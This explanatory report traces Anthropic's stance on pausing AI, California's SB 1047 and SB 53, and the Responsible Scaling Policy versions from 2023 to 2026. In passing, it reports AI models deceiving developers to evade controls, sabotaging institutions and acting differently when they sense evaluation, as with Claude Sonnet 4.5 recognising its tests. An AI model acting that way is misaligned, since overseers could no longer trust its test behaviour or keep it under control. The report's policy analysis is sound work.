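# Anthropic on pausing AI and on regulation: SB 1047, SB 53 and the Responsible Scaling Policy

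## 2023: No general pause, but a promise to stop under stated conditions

Anthropic is an artificial intelligence company in San Francisco that makes the Claude family of AI models. It is a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general AI models of its time. Its leaders believe such models could cause catastrophes, for instance by helping a terrorist design a pandemic or by escaping their makers' control. Since 2023 the company has had to explain what governments should require of AI developers and whether developers should pause work on more capable models. Its positions have changed over that time, as shown by its voluntary safety policy, its responses to two California bills (SB 1047 and SB 53) and the essays of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In 2023 Amodei asked Congress for mandatory testing, and the company promised to stop its own training if its safeguards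 fell behind. By late 2026 he wanted slower development and binding law, though he still called a pause infeasible and undesirable.

### Why a worried company builds the technology

A group of OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 because they thought OpenAI had become too commercial. Roose (2023) reports in *Anthropic's Claude Is Competing With ChatGPT. Even Its Builders Fear AI* that several founders had worked on scaling laws, which describe how a model's abilities grow with the data and computing power used to train it. They feared that ever larger models would soon become dangerous. They first considered doing safety research on other companies' systems, but decided that this would be inadequate and that they needed to build their own models, with hundreds of millions of dollars for chips.

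Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety*, published on 8 March 2023, is the fullest early statement of the reasoning. The company argued that some of the worst problems, such as a model that successfully deceives people, may arise only in systems near human level, so nobody can study them properly on small ones. It also argued that some safety methods work only on large models, including constitutional AI, in which developers give a model written principles and use a model to check its answers against them. And if large models do turn out to be very dangerous, proving it would require a large model. The company conceded that safety-minded research could also hasten the dangerous technology. As an example of restraint, it said it had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research, releasing it only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

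Anthropic hopes to make other companies more careful through what it calls a race to the top, in which a leading company with good safety practices pushes its rivals to adopt them. Anthropic first has to stay near the frontier, because rivals have little reason to watch a company with a weak model. It then develops a safeguard, puts it into a product that people buy, and publishes the method, which makes it hard for anyone to claim that the safeguard is impossible or ruinous. Rivals without the safeguard presumably look worse to customers and regulators, so they copy it or try to beat it, and the leader has to improve again. Ben Mann, one of Anthropic's founders, told Roose that he wanted companies to compete over whose model was the safest.

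Competition can just as easily work against safety. A company that must stay near the frontier has to keep training larger models, and its rivals may respond to those models and ignore the safeguards. A fund-raising document that leaked in 2023 suggested that Anthropic wanted as much as $5 billion to train a model ten times as capable as the best then available. Percy Liang, a computer scientist at Stanford, told Roose that a developer who really believes AI poses an existential risk to humanity should stop building more advanced language models.

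Amodei replied that a safe model that never ships does nothing for people who are using somebody else's. He also argued that the discoveries that make models dangerous often help make them safer, and that if everyone of good conscience refused to build AI, only people who ignored such scruples would build it. These are decent arguments against one company leaving the field, but they are much weaker against everybody stopping at once, since a halt that binds every developer leaves no unscrupulous one to take over. To reject a universal halt, Anthropic also needed to show that it could not happen or that it would deprive safety research of the models it needs. In its main statements of 2023, the company argued that a halt would hurt safety research and largely assumed that one could not happen.

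### The open letter and the case for halting

On 22 March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It asked for the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Meanwhile, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, under outside audit, that made any system following them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm that AI causes. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that other AI research and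 the use of products already on the market could continue.

The letter drew more than 30,000 signatures in six months, according to the Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023). The pause did not happen. No firm policy put it into effect, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company a few months later, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Sorta Calls for Pause on AI Development* (2026).

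Two weeks before the letter, Anthropic had set out its own thinking about stopping in *Core views*. It wrote that it might prefer progress slow enough to spread the transition over centuries, but that it had to prepare for what it expected. It said that what the world should do depended on how hard it is to make advanced AI safe, which nobody knew. Existing techniques might already be nearly sufficient. Catastrophe might be a real possibility that a large scientific effort could avert, and Anthropic expected to be most useful in this case. Or safety might be essentially unsolvable, in which case "we must not develop or deploy very advanced AI systems", and Anthropic's job would be to collect the evidence and sound the alarm. In a situation almost that bad, it foresaw a collective effort on safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime".

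So Anthropic accepted in principle that everyone might have to stop, but it disagreed with the letter's signatories about the burden of proof. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only once there was good reason to be confident that the effects would be positive. Anthropic meant to keep building and watch for signs of the bad case. But it also said that these signs might be sudden and hard to spot, so it should act as though the bad case might be true until it had sufficient evidence otherwise. That made its position harder to defend. Taken literally, the remark is much closer to the letter than anything the company did in 2023.

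### What Amodei asked of the Senate

On 25 July, Amodei testified before a Senate subcommittee alongside two academic AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) began by saying that developers were using two to five times as many chips each year to train a model, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, those rates come to roughly six- to twentyfold growth a year.

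He then described six months of work with biosecurity experts. Some steps in making a biological weapon need knowledge that can't be found in textbooks or through search engines. The models of 2023 could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei extrapolated that within two or three years, without safeguards, models might fill in all of them. He described the experiments only in outline, so outsiders could not check how steep the trend behind his forecast was.

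He mainly asked for a regime of testing and auditing. New models should have to pass safety tests at checkpoints during training and again before release, much as cars and aircraft do, and he suggested that Congress could make this compulsory. Because developers find AI systems hard to control even when they prioritize safety, he said strict standards might bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development", and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He hoped that companies would instead race to be the first able to deploy safely. To keep the United States from losing its lead in the meantime, he wanted tighter control of the chip supply and better protection of trained models against theft.

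The official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that he went further under questioning. He favoured "prior restraint" on dangerous systems, plus a power to recall a model that the tests had wrongly cleared. He did not mind whether a new agency or an existing one did the work, so long as restraints were in place by 2025 or 2026. Without them, he told the senators, "we're going to have a really bad time". The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, said that some experts wanted to pause AI development, but that he did not think it would happen because the industry was in a gold rush.

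Amodei's written testimony does not call for a general pause. He argued that if the United States gave up the technology, it would hand the power and the risks to its adversaries, which is an objection to one country stopping alone. But he did ask for a law requiring models to pass tests before release, which he expected might slow the whole field. That is a much stronger request than making companies disclose what they do.

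### The Responsible Scaling Policy, version 1.0

Congress passed no such law, but in September Anthropic adopted its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy for managing catastrophic risk from its models (Anthropic, 2023). The company defined a catastrophe as harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it.

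The policy sorts models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), patterned on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous pathogens. Each level sets the safeguards required for a given degree of dangerous capability.

| Level | What the model can do | What the company must do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ASL-1 | Nothing catastrophic; a chess program, for example | Nothing |
| ASL-2 (Claude 2) | Shows early signs of dangerous abilities, too unreliable to be useful | Guard against opportunistic thieves; train the model to refuse harmful requests; test for signs of ASL-3 |
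| ASL-3 | Substantially raises the risk of catastrophic misuse over search engines and textbooks, or shows low-level autonomy | Make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states; release only after expert attackers fail to draw out dangerous help |
| ASL-4 and above | Left open in 2023 | Write the definition and tests before training any ASL-3 model |

The Responsible Scaling Policy is a set of if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability, work must halt unless stated safeguards are in place. In its announcement, Anthropic wrote that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when scaling outstrips the company's ability to comply with its safety procedures. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic's statement for the British government, contains the same clause. The full policy explicitly commits the company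 to "pause the scaling" and requires it to manage its finances so that it can afford to do so.

Anthropic saw this as a more exact form of the race to the top. A company under such a policy cannot train its next model until it has solved the current safety problem, so its commercial interest in that model gives it a reason to do safety work. If every frontier developer adopted the same rule, they would all be competing to solve safety problems first. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within a year, which supports the theory, though copying a framework is much easier than halting training.

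### From a test result to a halt

Suppose Anthropic is training a successor to Claude 2 under these rules, and the concern is bioweapons. It must test the model every three months and also each time effective compute grows fourfold. Effective compute is roughly the computing power that training would have taken without any improvement in technique, so it rises with better algorithms as well as more chips. That November, *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the UK AI Safety Summit* put the growth in available computation at eightfold a year. At that rate, a fourfold increase takes about eight months, and less once algorithms improve too.

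Testers might begin with multiple-choice questions on biology and move to harder tests if the model does well. They have to measure the model's knowledge even when it refuses to answer. A model that refuses to discuss pathogens may still contain the knowledge, and someone who stole the model could probably remove the refusals for under 1 per cent of the training cost.

Anthropic aimed to set the alarm low enough that a model that just triggers it would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous. If the alarm is at 1 and the danger line is at 6, a model that narrowly misses the alarm, at 0.99, can grow to about 4 before the next test. That test would then trigger the alarm while the model is still below the danger line.

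If the ASL-3 security already exists, the company switches it on and continues training. If not, the company pauses training while staff work out whether the alarm was false. If they decide it was, they write better tests, amend the policy and resume. If the model really is close to the line, training stays paused until the security is ready. If the model has already crossed the line, the company locks down its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and senior staff, including the chief executive, decide whether to delete them. Customers keep access to the older models throughout.

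Security measures alone allow Anthropic to train the new model but not to release it. Anthropic can release it only if leading experts, after spending at least many dozens of hours on each dangerous subject, fail to get useful help from the model with its safeguards running.

The policy's route from test to halt is short, but the measurements were less reliable than the scheme needed. Anthropic reviewed the first year in October 2024, and the review is still in the policy's public update log (Anthropic, 2026). One round of tests ran three days late, which hardly matters. Some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one domain, the company had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods could not predict the buffer with confidence, and it relied on observation and rough estimates. It judged the risk to be minimal, which is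 plausible for the models of 2024, but the buffer was what made it safe to continue training between tests.

### Three arrangements that share a name

People in this debate use the word "pause" for different things, and an argument against one may have no force against another.

In a general pause, all frontier developers halt together, whatever their own tests show. The signatories of the March letter wanted this. It addresses the complaint that reckless developers will overtake careful ones, but it requires rivals to agree and a way to check that they comply, so no single company can bring it about.

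A company can adopt a conditional pause without anyone else's consent. It stops when its tests reach a threshold it has set, while other developers continue, so the danger from their models remains and the company that paused is at a disadvantage. This tempts the company to continue too, and Version 1.0 was fairly strict about that temptation. Anthropic ruled out using other companies' dangerous models to excuse its own, and it expected to loosen the policy substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling towards imminent global catastrophe. Yet Anthropic's own staff judged the test results, and its board could rewrite the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees the company had created. Nobody outside Anthropic could enforce the promise, and the company dropped it in 2026.

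A pause required by law applies to every developer under the law's jurisdiction, and a company's board cannot vote to end it. It may be general, like the moratorium the signatories wanted as a fallback, or conditional, like the regime Amodei described to the Senate, in which a model that fails its tests stays off the market. Domestic competitors share the burden of caution under such a law, but developers abroad are not bound by it. A legislature also has to pass the law, and the companies it would bind can contest its terms.

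## 2024 and 2025: From amending SB 1047 to endorsing SB 53

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047) in the California legislature. The bill would have legally required developers of the largest models to have safety frameworks like Anthropic's RSP. Congress had not passed a binding law of this kind.

By July the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million (law firm Orrick, 2024). It required each developer to write a safety and security protocol, the bill's term for a safety framework. The protocol's tests had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not cause a catastrophe, meaning mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The bill also required developers to consider guidance from a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. In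 June the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had proposed placing the Division under a Board of Frontier Models, letting it update the definition of a covered model from 2027, and requiring outside audits from 2028.

The bill would have let the state sue a developer for inadequate precautions before any harm had happened. Anthropic wanted to change this pre-harm enforcement more than anything else in the bill. For example, if a developer's protocol left out tests of whether its model could help make biological weapons, the state could have sought large penalties in court even though nobody had used the model to make one.

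### What Anthropic asked for in July

On 23 July, Anthropic (2024) told Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, that it did not support SB 1047 but would if the legislature made all the changes Anthropic had proposed. It did not commit to supporting the bill if the legislature made only some of them.

Anthropic accepted much of Wiener's case. It wrote that companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risk, that frontier developers should have to publish a safety plan, and that the public deserved honesty about how the plan worked. But it did not want the state to decide what went into the plan, because it thought the field was too young. Its leaders, including Amodei, had spent months on the RSP, and the first product launch under it still exposed many ambiguities. Anthropic argued that an agency with no experience building frontier models could easily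 require the wrong precautions.

Anthropic proposed deterrence instead. A developer would write and publish its own plan. Before a disaster, the state could act only if the developer had no plan, failed to carry it out, lied about it or posed an imminent catastrophic risk. After a disaster, a court deciding whether the developer had taken reasonable care would consider how good the plan was. In the bioweapons example, the state could no longer sue over the missing tests. But if terrorists later used the model to kill thousands of people, the missing tests would count against the developer, which might share liability with the terrorists. Anthropic granted that no court would blame a laptop maker for an attack planned on a laptop, but argued that AI developers are different because they can train a model to avoid destructive behaviour.

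The other requests were smaller:

- Abolish the Frontier Model Division, since a state that no longer set standards would not need an agency to write them. The existing Government Operations Agency could raise the thresholds for covered models.
- Drop the checks on customers who buy large amounts of cloud computing, which duplicated federal rules, and the rules on uniform pricing, which had nothing to do with catastrophes.
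- Protect whistleblowers only when they report false statements about the safety plan or failures to follow it, because a broader rule might encourage leaks of trade secrets. Leave out contractors, a group that could include food vendors.
- Allow 15 days to report an incident instead of 72 hours, so that staff could deal with the incident first.
- Let a developer lock down a dangerous model's weights and keep a few secure copies, because deleting them all would destroy a very expensive asset.
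- Relax the demand for exact, reproducible test procedures, which might lock the industry into poor methods, and remove wording that might have kept outsiders from testing a model until somebody had already tested it.
- Treat a modified version of another company's model as new only if the modification cost $10 million or 10 per cent of the original, whichever was greater, so that smaller companies stayed outside the law.
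- Remove criminal penalties as inessential, leave authorised military and intelligence operations to federal law, and have developers publish a redacted plan, since the Division would no longer exist to receive filings.

Many of these changes would have reduced safety only a little, but the move to deterrence gave up a good deal of protection. A catastrophe could easily cost more than a developer is worth, and a company that would go bankrupt either way gains little from extra precautions. Anthropic thought the scheme would appeal to honest sceptics, who could ignore risks they did not believe in "at their own peril", but most of the peril would fall on other people. A year earlier, Amodei had told senators that he favoured stopping dangerous systems before release. Anthropic pointed Wicks to this testimony as evidence of the danger, but asked for a law without most of the remedy he had favoured.

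### Half the changes, and a hesitant yes

The California Legislature amended the bill on 19 and 22 August, according to *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The amendments removed the Frontier Model Division, replaced criminal penalties for perjury with civil ones, and changed the developer's duty from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". The attorney general could seek penalties only after harm or when a threat to public safety was imminent. The quality of a developer's protocol would count in judging its liability, as Anthropic had asked.

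In a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom that Amodei signed on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) called the new bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original" and judged that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. Anthropic said that some developers still had no safety plan, that others had vague ones, and that nothing prevented a company from misleading the public about its test results. It expected the bill to end these problems and the liability rule to give companies a reason to make their plans work. It also now thought that a company like itself could manage the compliance burden.

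Anthropic still worried that prescriptive rules might return through the auditors. Under the amended bill, the Government Operations Agency could issue only non-binding guidance on safety plans, but it could set binding requirements for the audits. The auditors would then check compliance with the whole bill, including its broad language on reasonable care. Developers had to undergo the audit, though they did not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. The attorney general could also still seek a court order against a developer before any harm had happened. The legislature had kept the checks on cloud customers, the 72-hour deadline and the broad protection for whistleblowers.

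Anthropic told Newsom that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years, and that detailed rules might make sense in two to three years, once the industry knew what worked. Serious misuse could well come before the rules, so Anthropic proposed combining mandatory transparency with liability or some other hard incentive in the meantime. It warned that with transparency alone, companies could publish very weak plans and face nothing worse than public disapproval.

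The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, reprinted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was high-risk. Yet he agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" before acting. Anthropic's amendments did not address his main objection, and the company had defended the size threshold because it spared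 smaller developers.

### The proposed ban on state laws

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Overriding state law with federal law in this way is called preemption. Amodei argued against the bill's ban in a *New York Times* essay in June. He thought that ten years was far too blunt because AI could fundamentally change the world within two, and that Congress had no federal rules ready to replace the state laws. He proposed a national transparency standard that would require frontier developers to publish how they test their models and limit the risks.

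The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. Supporters of preemption tried again later in the year, and in December President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. In his essay, Amodei had accepted that a federal transparency standard could replace state laws once Congress passed one. That arrangement could also have blocked states from going further than transparency.

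### What SB 53 requires

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics and policy experts how California should regulate frontier models. In their June 2025 report, they recommended a "trust but verify" approach. On 9 July, Wiener announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* that he was adding their recommendations to SB 53, a bill already before the legislature. SB 53 became a transparency law that requires developers to disclose safety plans, test results and incidents but does not prescribe safeguards. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly one year after vetoing SB 1047.

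SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but most of the duties, which the committee set out in September 2025, fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model is dangerous, what they do about the danger, how they use outside evaluators and how they protect the model's weights from theft. They must follow the framework, review it every year, and publish and justify any important change within 30 days. When they release a model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

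Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the same office, and 24 hours to warn the authorities if people are in imminent danger. Reportable incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Employees who assess or manage these risks can report serious dangers or violations without retaliation. A large developer that fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation.

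Amendments of 5 September, a few days before the committee's hearing, weakened the bill. They cut the maximum fine, which had been $10 million, and dropped the outside audits that were to begin in 2030. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covered, simplified the disclosures, and excluded contractors from the whistleblower protection, which left outside auditors and testers without it. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the late changes weakened safeguards that critics had sought. The committee attributed the amendments to the concerns of the bill's opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups still wanted more changes. They objected in particular to the revenue threshold, arguing that a small company such as China's DeepSeek could also build a dangerous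 model.

Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September. It said it would have preferred a federal law, but that powerful AI "won't wait for consensus in Washington". The bill would mostly formalise what Anthropic and several rivals already did, so complying would take the company little extra effort. Anthropic's best argument was that, without a law, developers of more powerful models might cut back their safety work and disclosures to keep up with one another. This was an admission that competition could lower safety standards instead of raising them in a race to the top. Anthropic also praised SB 53 for avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047, a harsher description of the earlier bill than it had given Newsom in August 2024.

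| Provision | SB 1047, July 2024 | Anthropic's requests | Final SB 1047 | SB 53 as enacted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | Models over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Keep the thresholds; let an agency raise them | Same thresholds; a board may update them | Models over 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million revenue |
| Safety plan | Must give "reasonable assurance" against catastrophe | Company decides the contents | Must show "reasonable care" | Company decides the contents |
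| Dangerous models | No release at unreasonable risk | State acts only if catastrophe is imminent | No release at unreasonable risk | No bar on release |
| Pre-harm enforcement | Penalties for inadequate precautions | Only for a missing plan, failure to follow it, false statements or imminent catastrophe | Penalties only if the threat is imminent; court orders possible earlier | Fines for failing to disclose, report or follow the framework |
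| Liability after a catastrophe | No link to the quality of the plan | Quality of the plan counts | Quality of the plan counts | No new liability |
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | Division abolished; some powers move to a state agency | No new regulator |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | No change requested | Annual | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent |
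| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees only, on narrower subjects | Largely unchanged | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Cloud customer checks | Required | Remove | Required | None |
| Maximum penalty | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeats | No change requested | 10%, then 30% | $1 million per violation |

### Did Anthropic dilute the law?

In 2024, Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, said that Anthropic was trying to gut the proposed regulator and prevent enforcement until after a catastrophe. He compared this to forbidding the US drug regulator from requiring clinical trials. He was largely right about the content of the amendments. Anthropic asked the legislature to remove powers that the state could have used before a disaster, and the legislature removed some of them.

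Others thought the amended bill was still too strict. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it well-intentioned but ill informed. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener the same day Anthropic wrote to Newsom. He argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would drive engineers out of California.

Amodei gave his account in a long post on X in December 2026, which 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reproduces in full in Chinese. He wrote that all the big companies hated SB 1047, that Newsom was almost certain to veto it unless at least one of them became neutral, and that Anthropic was not yet big enough to count. Amodei spent several hours a day for weeks studying the bill and drafting alternatives, and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. By his account he almost succeeded,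 but they decided that even the amended version was too strict. He later phoned Newsom to repeat Anthropic's support. He also blamed safety advocates for pushing too strong a bill and making it a partisan cause, which he thinks helped an anti-regulation coalition form.

The veto fits Amodei's view that the original bill had no chance. But the concessions did not produce a law either, and Newsom's stated reasons applied about equally to both versions. It is impossible to know whether a compromise with another large company would have changed Newsom's mind, and Amodei is the only source for how close the industry came to softening its position.

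SB 53 is harder to defend by the standard Anthropic set in August 2024. Apart from the missing liability rule, it looks a lot like the company's July proposal. Developers write their own plans, the state punishes dishonesty, incident reports are due within 15 days, and contractors get no protection. But liability was supposed to make the plans good, and SB 53 creates no new liability for harm, as Wiener's office confirmed in *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*. The state can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a weak one. The largest fine for a single violation is at most 0.2 per cent of such a developer's annual revenue. Under SB 1047, a first penalty could have reached $10 million even for the cheapest model covered.

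Amodei denies that Anthropic wanted such a weak law. In the same post he wrote that the company had prepared a stronger draft that became one of the inputs to SB 53, and that the bill's authors then had to compromise so that at least one other large AI company would be neutral. The public record supports this in part. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it asked for more detail about developers' tests and for regulators to be able to update the rules. It also warned that a threshold based on computing power might miss some powerful models. The September amendments had just simplified the disclosures and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the law's coverage. The committee's explanation that the amendments answered the bill's opponents also fits Amodei's account, since Anthropic was a supporter.

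However, Anthropic does not appear to have published the stronger draft, so outsiders cannot tell whether it included audits, larger fines or liability. In its endorsement, three days after the amendments, the company did not object to the removal of the audits or the tenfold cut in the fine. It had also asked for contractors to be excluded from SB 1047. Its later conduct is better evidence that it would accept stricter regulation than SB 53. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that in 2026 Anthropic broke with the other two companies over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months.

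## January to June 2026: The case against stopping, and the end of the company's own pause commitment

Amodei's support for a transparency law did not extend to a halt. On the podcast *Cheeky Pint* in 2025, he said he was "not at all an advocate" of pausing the technology, because he thought a pause was not possible. Foreign adversaries would keep building, and even his modest proposals had set trillions of dollars of capital against him. He made the case at more length in January 2026, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Taken together, the interview and the essay rest on four premises:

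1. The recipe for powerful AI is simple, mostly data and computing power. If one company declines to build it, others will build it nearly as fast.
2. If every company in the democracies stopped, by agreement or by law, authoritarian countries would carry on.
3. Nobody could persuade those countries to stop, because the technology has such economic and military value and no meaningful mechanism exists to enforce a deal.
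4. AI earns so much money that even mild restraints struggle to get through American politics.

Amodei concluded that stopping "or even substantially slowing the technology is fundamentally untenable". In January he supported at most a "slight moderation", but by the autumn he was calling for slower development.

The simple recipe is an argument only against one company pausing alone, and the authoritarian states are a problem only for a pause limited to democracies. Amodei's case against a worldwide pause that includes China therefore depends almost entirely on the difficulty of reaching and enforcing a deal. He asserted that difficulty in one sentence, without discussing how inspectors might check a data centre or what a government might accept in return. The money is an obstacle to any pause that needs a law, but it is equally an obstacle to the regulation he wanted.

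Amodei's own plan also weakens the claim about slowing. He wanted the democracies to deny chips and chip-making equipment to autocracies, which he thought could hold them back for a few years at most. The democracies could then "spend" this lead on building AI more carefully. If the lead is real, they can slow down by about that much without falling behind. And if advanced AI depends on chips that few countries can make, inspectors enforcing a halt could presumably count those chips.

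Amodei argued in the essay that governments should start with limited rules while they learn whether the evidence supports stronger ones, because rules can destroy economic value, coerce people who doubt the risks and provoke a backlash. He accepted that much stronger action might eventually be right. But he thought that powerful AI, meaning a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, could be one to two years away, which leaves little time to collect the evidence and pass a law. The evidence may also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognised some of Anthropic's safety tests as tests, and when researchers altered a model's internal state so that it no longer believed it was being evaluated, it behaved worse. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that "at some point, restraint means no one hears what you are saying".

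### What replaced the pause clause

The premise about rivals also weakened the case for Anthropic's own 2023 promise to stop training when its safeguards fell behind. The company had already loosened that promise once. Version 1.0 of the RSP allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a blog post for the research organisation GovAI, that the second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections.

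Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, removed the general commitment to pause. The company argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. It said this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for.

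In its announcement, Anthropic gave three reasons why the old scheme no longer worked. First, the scheme's thresholds had proved unclear. In biology, for example, Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models had arrived by the time it finished. Second, Washington had turned against regulation. Third, one company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

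The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

| What the models can do | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for every frontier developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections or better ones | Make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
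| Help expert teams make weapons far deadlier than COVID-19 | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses; warn policymakers about the worst pathways | Make the same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security against state hackers |
| Sabotage the work of an institution that relies on them | Report on the models' abilities, its monitoring and the risk | Make a strong argument that the models will not commit sabotage that leads towards catastrophe |
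| Do two years of AI progress in one | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and publish the findings | Make a strong argument that neither top-tier states, nor the company's own staff, nor the models themselves will cause a catastrophe |

The industry recommendations describe results, while much of Anthropic's own plan describes work it will do. The difference matters most in the last row, because Anthropic could log everything, run every test and publish the findings, and still be unable to show that a model is safe. The old policy would have required a pause at that point, whereas the new one requires Anthropic to explain why it is continuing.

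It does so mainly in Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months. These cover all its public models, plus any internal model that poses significant extra risk, including any that does large-scale research on its own. In each report, Anthropic must estimate the danger that remains after safeguards and explain whether the benefits justify it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally make the decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that rivals' models are just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In that case, Anthropic must also use the report to compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to get governments to act.

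The company must also maintain a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals meant to be hard but achievable. One goal was to write a "regulatory ladder" of policies that become stricter as the risk grows. Anthropic grades its own progress and can change the goals, though it says it will try not to weaken a goal merely because it is failing to meet it.

Outside experts must review a Risk Report only if it covers a model at the threshold in the table's last row and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial stake in Anthropic. They receive a nearly complete copy and publish their criticisms, but they cannot stop a release.

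### When Anthropic would still wait

An appendix on competitors preserves part of the old promise. Anthropic will delay development and release in two situations, both involving models at that same threshold. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. It also promises to make a significant effort to copy any better safeguard a rival has, if it could adopt it at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay while it does so.

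Suppose Anthropic has a model at the threshold and cannot show that it is safe, while two rivals, one careful and one careless, are a few months behind. The appendix would not require Anthropic to delay. Anthropic has no clear lead, and it need not wait to match the careful rival because the careless one cannot make a strong safety argument. Anthropic rewrote the policy to deal with this situation, a close race with one reckless competitor.

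Later revisions restored some of the caution but not the obligation to pause. By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) included a line, added in April, that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even in cases the appendix does not cover. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, which is a more substantial improvement. Anthropic also changed the threshold for automated research. A model now reaches it if it could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, plausibly because of automation. The second test would not count a speedup from AI tools if other factors slowed research by as much. The policy now guarantees access to the complete Risk Reports to at least 200 employees, fewer than under Version 3.0, which promised them to all staff with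 regular clearance.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, commented there that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP "binds them to a mast". Some had said they were ready to pause if they could not protect their models from state-backed hackers. Mowshowitz collected this and other complaints in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, including one about Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher. When a critic objected that the original policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Hubinger replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the pause clause and called the objection lazy.

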